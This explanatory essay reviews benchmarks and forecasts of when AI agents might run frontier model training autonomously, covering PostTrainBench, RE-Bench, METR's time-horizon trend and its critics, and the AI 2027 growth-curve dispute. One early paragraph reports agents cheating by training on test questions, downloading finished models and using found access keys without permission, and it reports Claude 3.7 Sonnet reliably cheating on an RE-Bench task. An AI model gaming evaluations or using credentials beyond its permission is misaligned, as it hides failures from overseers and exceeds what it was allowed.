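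The best agent in March, Claude Opus 4.6, had a weighted average of 23.2% across the whole test, while the model makers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so most agents had improved the models little more than a better prompt would have. Results also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on the tool-use benchmark, with a standard deviation of about 41 points.

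Agents sometimes beat the official versions. In ten hours on a single chip, one trained Google's Gemma model to 89% on tool use, compared with 67% for Google's own version. That is impressive for so little computing, but the agent had an easier task because it had to improve only one score, while Google needed a model that was good at many things.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to catch cheating, and gave any run it flagged the untrained model's score. On RE-Bench in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated so reliably on one task that Lifland and Jurkovic left the task out. In a real training run, an agent that raised the scores by cheating could hide a failure until the model was in use.

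By November 2026 the scores were much higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. The untrained model scored 4.5% and the official version scored 44.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, closing about 79% of that gap, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the gap across all four models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is too large to come only from the choice of Qwen3-4B.

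PostTrainBench is not yet saturated, though it may be soon. GPT-5.6 Sol already beats the official Qwen version on tool use, but its writing score is still less than a third of the official one. Researchers are also working to raise scores on the test. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that do this by giving agents a more structured way to search for data or plan experiments, and it generates practice tasks for training agents in post-training. Some future gains may come from practice at this kind of exercise, and an S-curve fitted to the scores would then overestimate how well agents will do other work.

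Scores on MLE-bench also rose after its first results. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a specialised agent that beat every system it was compared with on every measure. Of the tests here, RE-Bench is the most clearly saturated, at least by METR's pass mark. Its saturation fits a wider pattern. The first technical finding in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is that AI is outpacing the benchmarks meant to measure it.

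### From a solved test to a training run

Claude Opus 4.6 passed RE-Bench tasks 97% of the time but scored less than half as high as the official models on PostTrainBench. In both tests, the agent does machine-learning engineering to improve a score, but it starts from working code in RE-Bench and has to build everything itself in PostTrainBench. If results differ this much between two tests, they could differ even more between a test and a company's real work.

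Lifland and Jurkovic expected that agents able to saturate RE-Bench would still need substantial supervision on real tasks that take a day, since RE-Bench tasks need little background knowledge and no familiarity with a large codebase. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* argues that such an agent might be very far from a superhuman coder in practice.

Forecasters can try to list what is missing and estimate how long each item will take. The LessWrong post *Comments on AI 2027* quotes the objection that people are bad at making such lists and keep finding new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, although people had once thought chess would require general intelligence. People do seem to keep finding new gaps, but that doesn't show how large the next one will be. In 2026, testers began to measure part of that gap with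 open-ended research questions that have no score to optimize.

High scores on these tests are good evidence that agents have some of the skills needed for autonomous frontier training: writing training code, running small experiments and, in the case of PostTrainBench, narrow post-training. They are weak evidence that agents can choose what to train, because the tests set the goal, and almost no evidence that they can run a large cluster. Meta's Llama 3 run used about 21 million chip-hours in the 54 days for which Meta counted interruptions, two million times as many as one PostTrainBench run. At the same rate of interruptions per chip-hour, only about one PostTrainBench run in 5,000 would be interrupted.

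## METR's task-length trend, March 2025

Engineering tests such as RE-Bench cover a narrow range of difficulty, so they are informative only for a short time. In March 2025, METR published a measure that puts models as different as GPT-2 and o1 on one scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on 170 tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They then calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with 50% success. They found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

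### From tasks to a time horizon

The tasks come from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Time a person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data between formats (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make machine-learning code run faster |

METR created SWAA, short for software atomic actions, because early models such as GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute.

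Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempted the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks 558 times and succeeded 286 times. They had about five years of experience on average. METR set the length of each HCAST task to the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no successful timed attempt, and counted every RE-Bench task as eight hours. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks.

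Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a failure. Longer tasks were harder for AI. The logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. METR modelled this relationship with an S-curve for each model:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model, and gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble many others. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives

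80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes (the paper's abstract gives "around 50") and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so β is about 1 and the odds of success are about h ÷ t. By this formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 94% of the time on a four-minute task and 11% of the time on an eight-hour one.

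In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa explains that a 59-minute horizon measures the human labour an AI can replace, not the AI's own working time, which is usually much shorter.

A 50% horizon reflects which tasks an AI can do more than how reliably it does each one, so trying again often won't help. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined each AI's repeated attempts at each task in METR's later data. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

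### Doubling every seven months

The horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, rising from a few seconds at most for GPT-2 in 2019 to almost an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. They double every 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249). At 80% success, the horizons are about a fifth as long but double at nearly the same rate, every 213 days. The doubling time is 191 days without the SWAA tasks and the models from before 2023, so the trend does not depend on tasks that take a few seconds.

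Growth may have sped up in 2024. Among that year's models, the horizon doubled every 104 days, about twice as fast as the long-run trend, but there were too few models to rule out chance. Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth might have sped up because companies had begun to train models as agents, rewarding them for completing whole tasks. Such training could keep speeding up growth, or it could have given a one-time boost.

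The researchers also read failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked, while o1 did this in 2 of 32. That is encouraging for training runs, where much of the work is recovering from faults. However, o1 gave up early or submitted unchecked work in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1's failures were on harder tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

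### From 39 minutes to a working month

To turn the trend into a date, METR chose a threshold of one month of human work, or about 167 hours. One reason was that new employees start to become useful after roughly a month, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn its way around a company's work as they do. The paper's example starts from o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes:

167 hours ÷ 39 minutes ≈ 257, or about 8 doublings

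8 doublings × 218 days ≈ 4.8 years

The example uses a slightly longer doubling time than the headline figure of 212 days. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so an AI would reach the threshold around autumn 2029. The wait would be 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long, but only 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long. The last two rows of the table apply the same calculation to other figures from the paper.

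| Change to the example | Years after o1 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | Autumn 2029 |
| Doubling time twice as long | 9.6 | Mid 2034 |
| Present horizon half as long | 5.4 | Spring 2030 |
| 80% success, with a horizon a fifth as long | 6.2 | Early 2031 |
| Doubling time of 104 days, as in 2024 | 2.3 | Spring 2027 |

According to METR's blog post of the same title, even a tenfold error in the measured horizons would change the forecast date by only about two years.

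Kwa and colleagues then repeated the extrapolation thousands of times with random changes to the data. The central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. With the faster 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. These ranges cover only the uncertainty in measuring the past trend, not future changes in growth from causes such as compute limits or AI help with research, which Kwa and colleagues expected to matter once horizons reached tens of hours. They also don't account for the argument that an AI able to do every human task would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually speed up if such an AI is ever built.

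An AI with a one-month horizon could attempt most engineering jobs in a training run, but might not be reliable enough to do them unsupervised. If β stayed at about 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would have a 90% horizon of about 19 hours and a 99% horizon of less than two hours. These figures are rough. Kwa says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, far more than METR has. Because unnoticed errors are so costly in a frontier run, autonomous frontier training would probably come well after agents reached a one-month 50% horizon, unless they became very good at catching their own mistakes.

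### Checks against real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. None involve other people or agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. To see how much this matters, METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes and unclear scoring. The average task had 3.2 of these, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

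Each additional kind of messiness lowered success rates by about 8%, after allowing for task length. But AI improved just as fast on messy tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in roughly two years for both the messier and the tidier half.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the study's headline should have been its results on messy tasks, and points out that no model passed 30% on the messier half. Some of the gap between the two halves comes from length, since messier tasks also tend to be longer. A frontier training run would probably score above 8 on METR's 16-item messiness scale. One item is difficulty telling whether an effect came from the agent's own actions, and METR's example is a distributed computing system with occasional cascading slowdowns, which closely resembles a training cluster. The time horizon for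 running frontier training is probably shorter than METR's headline figure, even if it grows at the same rate.

METR also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that came with rough estimates of how long each would take an engineer.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 9 | 1 |
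| Claude 3 Opus | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 | 17 |
| o1 | 39 | 51 |

Growth was exponential here too, but the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR attributes the faster doubling to the time estimates, which assumed an engineer who already knew the code. Its contractors tried four of the problems estimated to take less than 15 minutes, and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two problems in the one-to-four-hour group, they took about as long as expected. Underestimating only the easy tasks made the weaker models look worse than they were, so progress seemed faster. The doubling time would not have changed if the estimates had been too low by the same factor for every task.

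The last check used five issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code, and AI success rates were more consistent with the contractors' times than with the maintainers'. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and AI models failed it in all 30 attempts.

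An AI with a one-month horizon is therefore more like a skilled newcomer with a month to spend than an experienced employee. The people who run frontier training know their systems well, and if they also work 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors, AI would need another two to four doublings to replace a month of their work, or 16 to 29 months at the long-run rate. Agents could narrow this gap if companies gave them good records of past runs, but five issues are too few to show how much that would help.

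### Few long tasks, all graded automatically

In 2025, the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks of that length in the original suite. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon considerably by training on a few similar tasks. Even without such training, a few unusually easy tasks could change the models' ranking.

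Replying to a similar complaint in the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive to make. The error bars are wide. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

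This is a strong objection to comparing individual models but a weaker one to the long-run trend, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon and much of the error cancels out when calculating the growth rate. The apparent speed-up since 2024 is less certain than the long-run trend. Kwa says his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that the lengths of most of the longer tasks were estimated rather than measured. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, recent growth will look faster or slower than it was.

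Companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, so models may do better on automatically graded tasks like METR's than on other work. Kwa concedes that to avoid any overstatement of real ability, a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard. Much of the work in a frontier run, such as choosing the data mix, can't be graded by a program at the time the work is done.

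Witkin also worries that models had seen the answers during training. About a third of the HCAST task families he could identify had public solutions. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons without public tasks. Most changed by less than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, mainly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on the public tasks. Memorised answers therefore probably explain little of the overall trend.

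### Human time as a yardstick

Witkin objects mainly to the human completion times. METR recruited people mostly through its staff's professional networks and got about three successful attempts per HCAST task. METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed, so most people could earn more by working slowly. Many were also working outside their speciality. Witkin concludes that the measured times are too long and so make AI look more capable than it is.

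Some of METR's other choices made its measured task times shorter. It ignored failed attempts, although someone who fails after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. It also used the geometric mean, which gives times about 20% shorter than an ordinary average.

Defenders of the graph often reply that errors in the human times don't affect the trend. Witkin answers that specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true trend shallower than the graph shows. The SWE-bench comparison shows that errors can vary with task length in this way, though there the growth looked too fast because the times for short tasks were underestimated.

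Suppose METR's times are right for tasks of a few seconds but five times too long for tasks of about an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would then be 12 minutes instead of 59. If GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, the horizon would have grown about 350-fold between the two models instead of 1,800-fold, with a doubling time of about nine months instead of seven. By this rough calculation, the lower starting point and slower growth together delay the one-month horizon from mid 2029 to about 2032. That is a serious delay, but it doesn't support Witkin's conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the graph.

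Random errors in task lengths matter less. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks are probably among the longest in the suite because their lengths were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, or half a doubling, though Barry is very unsure of the figure.

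The 80% horizon is harder to estimate. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because its method ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Barry found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models. Correcting a tenfold overestimate would delay any date based on the 80% horizon by almost two years. This would affect the AI 2027 forecast, because Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated from the 80% horizon.

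Human completion times, even if measured perfectly, would be an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. In one experiment, METR gave the files in a search task meaningless names and reworded the instructions. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it and guessed. The new wording led it to search more widely.

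The relationship also varies between kinds of work. METR later found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when AI had to operate a computer by sight. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and AI's success rate. Kwa had expected price to be a decent stand-in for hours of work, and wrote that he still didn't know why it wasn't.

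*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating each task's difficulty from how AI models perform on it, then using tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. Testers then don't need to time people on every new benchmark. But the conversion works only if difficulty and human time are related in the same way on the new tasks as on the timed ones, and nobody has checked this for running a large cluster.

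### The re-analysis of October 2026

Nguyen and Fithian tested that relationship on METR's own tasks. They used results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, from the larger suite behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the relationship:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log2 t)

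Here α is the AI's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method amounts to making f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allowed f to be curved but assumed it was the same for every AI. In their preferred version, tasks of the same length could also differ in difficulty.

They found that f was close to a straight line overall but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where human time barely predicts how hard a task is for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they used.

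The time people spend on instructions may be part of the explanation. When METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An AI reads almost instantly, so a task that takes a person 15 minutes could be little harder for it than one that takes 5.

The flat stretch mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals for some of these models, but the two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

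They also found that, once both are on the same scale, METR's horizons follow their estimates of AI ability, α, almost exactly, because METR's method uses an AI's results on all the tasks and the flat stretch covers only some of them. The seven-month trend is therefore good evidence of steady growth in AI's ability on these tasks, even where the minutes on the graph are misleading. The flat stretch probably didn't create the apparent speed-up in 2024, since the same pattern appears in α. The re-analysis assumes that the tasks resemble real work and that the human times mean the same thing from task to task, so it doesn't settle Witkin's complaints.

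The bigger problem for forecasts is extrapolating beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. A working month is two and a half doublings longer, or about 17 months of growth at the long-run rate. If f is flat there too, AIs could reach a one-month horizon soon after they master 30-hour tasks, up to 17 months ahead of the trend. If each doubling of length adds twice as much difficulty as before, they would reach it about 17 months behind the trend. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues, and testing this would require results on longer tasks.

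## The AI 2027 forecast and the dispute over its growth curve, April–June 2025

In April 2025, a month after METR published its trend, the AI 2027 forecasters extended it far beyond the longest tasks in METR's suite, which were 30 hours long. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR, used two methods to forecast when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. The forecasting company FutureSearch made its own estimates with the second method.

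### Extending the time horizon

The first method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and estimates how long the horizon will take to reach the level a superhuman coder needs. It then adds time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts a little because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. Finally, it shortens the estimate to allow for AI speeding up research. The ranges in brackets are 80% intervals.

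| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon, in working time | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
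| Extra time to become fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
| Lead of internal models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

The doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months, the figure of about 3.5 months since 2024, and the 2.5 months measured on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure probably deserved little weight because METR had doubts about the time estimates on that test.

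The two forecasters disagreed most about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought it would have to handle projects that take the best engineers about six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its contractors were slower than a company's own staff. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's contractors had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored like an AI, since they often failed or gave up. An AI might therefore beat people at many coding tasks long before its measured horizon reached months.

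To model the research speed-up, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms supplied half of AI progress and more compute the other half. In Lifland's median case, AI help multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived. Compute growth did not speed up, so overall progress at that point would be (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 4.75, times as fast. The simulation moved forward a day at a time and raised the multiplier as the AI got closer to that milestone.

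### Adding up the gaps

In the second method, the forecasters first estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, meaning reach a score of 1.5. The S-curve they fitted reached that score in 2026, but they did not use that date directly. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

The method then adds time for each ability that an AI could still lack after saturating RE-Bench. The table gives the median estimates in months, assuming progress continues at its 2024 pace.

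| Ability still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large changes to files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests, from a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects of a frontier AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
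| Thirtyfold speed and numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulation drew each gap from a wide range instead of adding the medians, then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research in the meantime. If no superhuman coder had arrived, it also halved the growth of the research workforce from about 2028 and of compute from 2029. This slowdown is one reason the intervals extend so far into the future.

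| Median year (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | Not used |
| Gaps method | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall view | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland trusted the gaps method more because it listed the obstacles explicitly instead of accounting for them by raising the required horizon. His overall forecast was later than either method's because he thought the factors they left out were more likely to delay progress than to speed it up.

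The gaps method is also more informative about training runs. Its example of interdependent projects is a large-scale training pipeline connected to pipelines for experiments and data analysis. An AI that had closed the first five gaps could probably write and maintain nearly all the software for a frontier run. It wouldn't need the thirtyfold speed and numbers, since agents could run the training at human speed. None of the gaps covers deciding what to train, but Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste of a median frontier researcher. If so, autonomous frontier training could come soon after the superhuman coder, or slightly before it.

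### Why FutureSearch came out later

FutureSearch roughly accepted the estimate for RE-Bench and expected the step to month-long projects to take less time than Lifland and Jurkovic did. Its later date comes from the remaining gaps. FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz listed four large differences from Lifland and Jurkovic's typical estimates: 14 months for working without feedback, 10 for unforeseen obstacles, 8 for large codebases, and 7 for cost and speed.

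The argument about feedback is that companies need some way to grade agents' work in order to train them. If a project takes a person six months, people may need about that long to produce example solutions or to check an AI's attempts. Schwarz found it hard to imagine companies developing an AI for such projects much faster than that. FutureSearch also pointed out that agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from making small changes and seeing whether the score rose, which they couldn't do on a task without a score.

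Lifland and Jurkovic expected skill at long, tidy projects to carry over to vaguer ones, because a long project already contains many parts that nobody grades. This is plausible, but Jurkovic's number doesn't match his reasoning. He estimated that the whole feedback gap would take 12 to 24 months to close and that earlier progress would already have closed about half of it, which leaves 6 to 12 months. He then entered a range of 0.5 to 18 months. The simulation set each range's median to the geometric mean of its endpoints, which here was only 3 months.

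For large codebases, Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend in how much code an AI can handle. FutureSearch doubted that a change of 20,000 lines is just a bigger version of a small one, and thought companies might have to generate artificial examples to train on, which would be slow. Schwarz was most concerned about teamwork among the unforeseen obstacles. Even on a single project, agents have to agree on an approach, divide the work and fit the pieces together.

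FutureSearch was probably right about cost and speed. It expected the price of a given level of AI ability to fall about tenfold a year, whereas Lifland relied partly on Epoch AI's estimate of fiftyfold. In December 2025, Lifland found a mistake in his calculation, which had originally given 6.9 months. The corrected version gives about 8 or 23 months, depending on the data used, and FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months lies between the two.

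For a training run, the feedback gap matters most, because nobody can grade much of the work until the run ends. Even if Schwarz was too pessimistic about coding, his argument is a good reason to expect a delay between automated coding and autonomous frontier training.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland's required horizon was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet both got a median of 2027 from the time-horizon method. The main reason is the superexponential curve, to which they gave a 45% and a 40% chance. Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

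T + T(1 − r) + T(1 − r)² + … + T(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ = T × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) ÷ r

As n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only T ÷ r months. With T = 4.5 and r = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t ÷ 45)^(−6.58)

The exponent is ln 2 ÷ ln 0.9. The expression in brackets reaches zero at 45 months, and the formula has no meaning after that.

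The next table shows how long the horizon takes to reach each forecaster's threshold for different values of r, leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Time saved on each doubling (r) | Months to Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Months to Lifland's 10 years | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The disagreement about the threshold shifts the forecast date by 28 months under constant doubling, but by less than 8 months with r at 10%. Even Lifland's full range, from one month to 1,200 years, then covers only about 13 months of calendar time, compared with more than five years under constant doubling. The curve therefore makes the threshold, which nobody knew how to estimate, much less important, but it makes the date depend on r, for which there was even less evidence. The April version used a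 single value of 10% for r in every superexponential run.

The curve matters much less in the gaps method because the horizon only has to grow from about 3 hours to about 90, or about five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months at a constant pace, or about 12 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before.

### The case for faster doublings

The main argument for a superexponential curve, which METR also made in its original study, comes from the definition of a time horizon. If an AI succeeded more than 80% of the time on tasks of every length, its 80% horizon would be infinite. Constant doubling never produces an infinite horizon in a finite time. So if anyone builds an AI that matches experts on tasks of any length, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Such an AI would still be limited to what people can do given enough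 time.

At first, Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure the argument worked. METR counts how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than people, and people also fail more often on longer tasks. If a very capable AI's success rate kept falling as tasks got longer, it would eventually drop below 80%, and the horizon would be finite, though perhaps enormous.

By December 2025 they were more confident. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland imagines human coders who work 100 times as fast as normal, so they can make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary coder needs for one. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success and the coder can tell which one worked, the chance of success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The success rate would then stay above 80% at every task length where a single attempt has at least a 2%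 chance.

This example makes an infinite horizon for coding more believable, but it doesn't carry over to frontier training. Thinking 100 times as fast doesn't make the chips run faster, so an agent could not fit 100 full-scale runs into the time of one. The agent also would often be unable to tell early in a run whether it had chosen the right data.

A more serious weakness is that the argument gives neither a date for the change nor a value for r. Growth could stay close to exponential until AI is nearly as good as experts at everything, and only then accelerate sharply. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is conceivable but thinks a more gradual change is more likely.

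Its second argument is that going from one-year to two-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years without needing a special skill for twenty-year projects. He worked on one stage at a time and revised his plans when something went wrong. An AI that had learned to plan, split up work and correct its mistakes could likewise reuse those skills on projects of any length.

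Lifland later estimated how hard various increases in the horizon would be, then worked out what his answers implied about the curve. Comparing a rise from one to four hours with a rise from one to four weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 30%. If his intuitions are right, assuming a constant 10% overstates how much easier each doubling gets for short tasks and understates it for long ones. He expected the change to become substantial once horizons reached weeks or months, but METR had no tasks that long, so its data could not be used to check this.

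titotal, whose critique appeared in June 2025, thought the argument about skills might run the other way for AI. Tutorials and worked examples are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for year-long ones, and today's models depend heavily on examples. *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains AI's trouble with long tasks in a similar way. A company can have a model predict the next token a billion times, but playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours. If each longer horizon required practice on tasks of that length, doublings would get slower. Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this possibility too, but gave slower doublings only a 10% chance.

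The forecasters had also argued that growth was faster than it looked because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this argument was backwards. If GPT-4 was released seven months after it was trained and later models only one month after, their training dates were further apart than their release dates, so true growth was slower. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

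The infinite-horizon argument makes some eventual speed-up fairly likely, but it gives little support to a 40% or 45% chance that the speed-up had already begun in early 2025, when horizons were 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project now says that its early reasoning was underdeveloped, but that it should have given superexponential growth more weight.

### titotal's objections and the replies

titotal, a computational physicist, read the simulation's code as well as the published description. One objection was that the superexponential curve hardly depends on how capable AI is today. The time to an infinite horizon, T ÷ r, does not include the starting horizon at all. titotal reported that a Reddit user had changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a level at which an AI could do nothing useful. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved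 to 2035 because many of the simulated runs used other curves.

Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. Those doublings would delay Jurkovic's threshold by more than 13 years if each took a constant 4.5 months, compared with 15 months on the superexponential curve.

The AI Futures Project objected to changing the starting horizon alone. Under its theory, doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI would also have a much longer first doubling, and the whole curve would shift later. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it doesn't address the possibility that METR measured today's horizon wrongly, in which case the observed doubling time would stay the same. If the 80% horizons were ten times too long, as Jonas Moss later argued, correcting them would delay the date by 15 months under constant 4.5-month doubling, but by less than five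 months under the superexponential curve. The April forecast also treated the 15-minute figure as exact, despite METR's wide error bars. The AI Futures Project thought that adding a range would make little difference.

titotal also doubted that the last stretch of the curve made physical sense. With the median inputs, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. Compute, training data and staff would barely change in that time, and the simulation counts any help from AI researchers separately. This is a strong objection to taking the infinite horizon literally, but a weaker one to the forecast itself, which needed much shorter horizons. On the way to Jurkovic's threshold, the fastest doubling takes about seven weeks. Lifland's threshold requires doublings in about four weeks, which is harder to defend.

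#### The fit to the past

To test the AI 2027 forecast, titotal ran it backwards and found that the superexponential curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly once it included the research speed-up. The simulation also implied that algorithmic progress in 2022 ran at about 0.6 times its normal speed. This made no sense, because researchers hardly used AI then, so it couldn't have slowed them down that much.

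The cause turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant the benefit from AI, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow exponentially. The code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially instead. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, the two versions give

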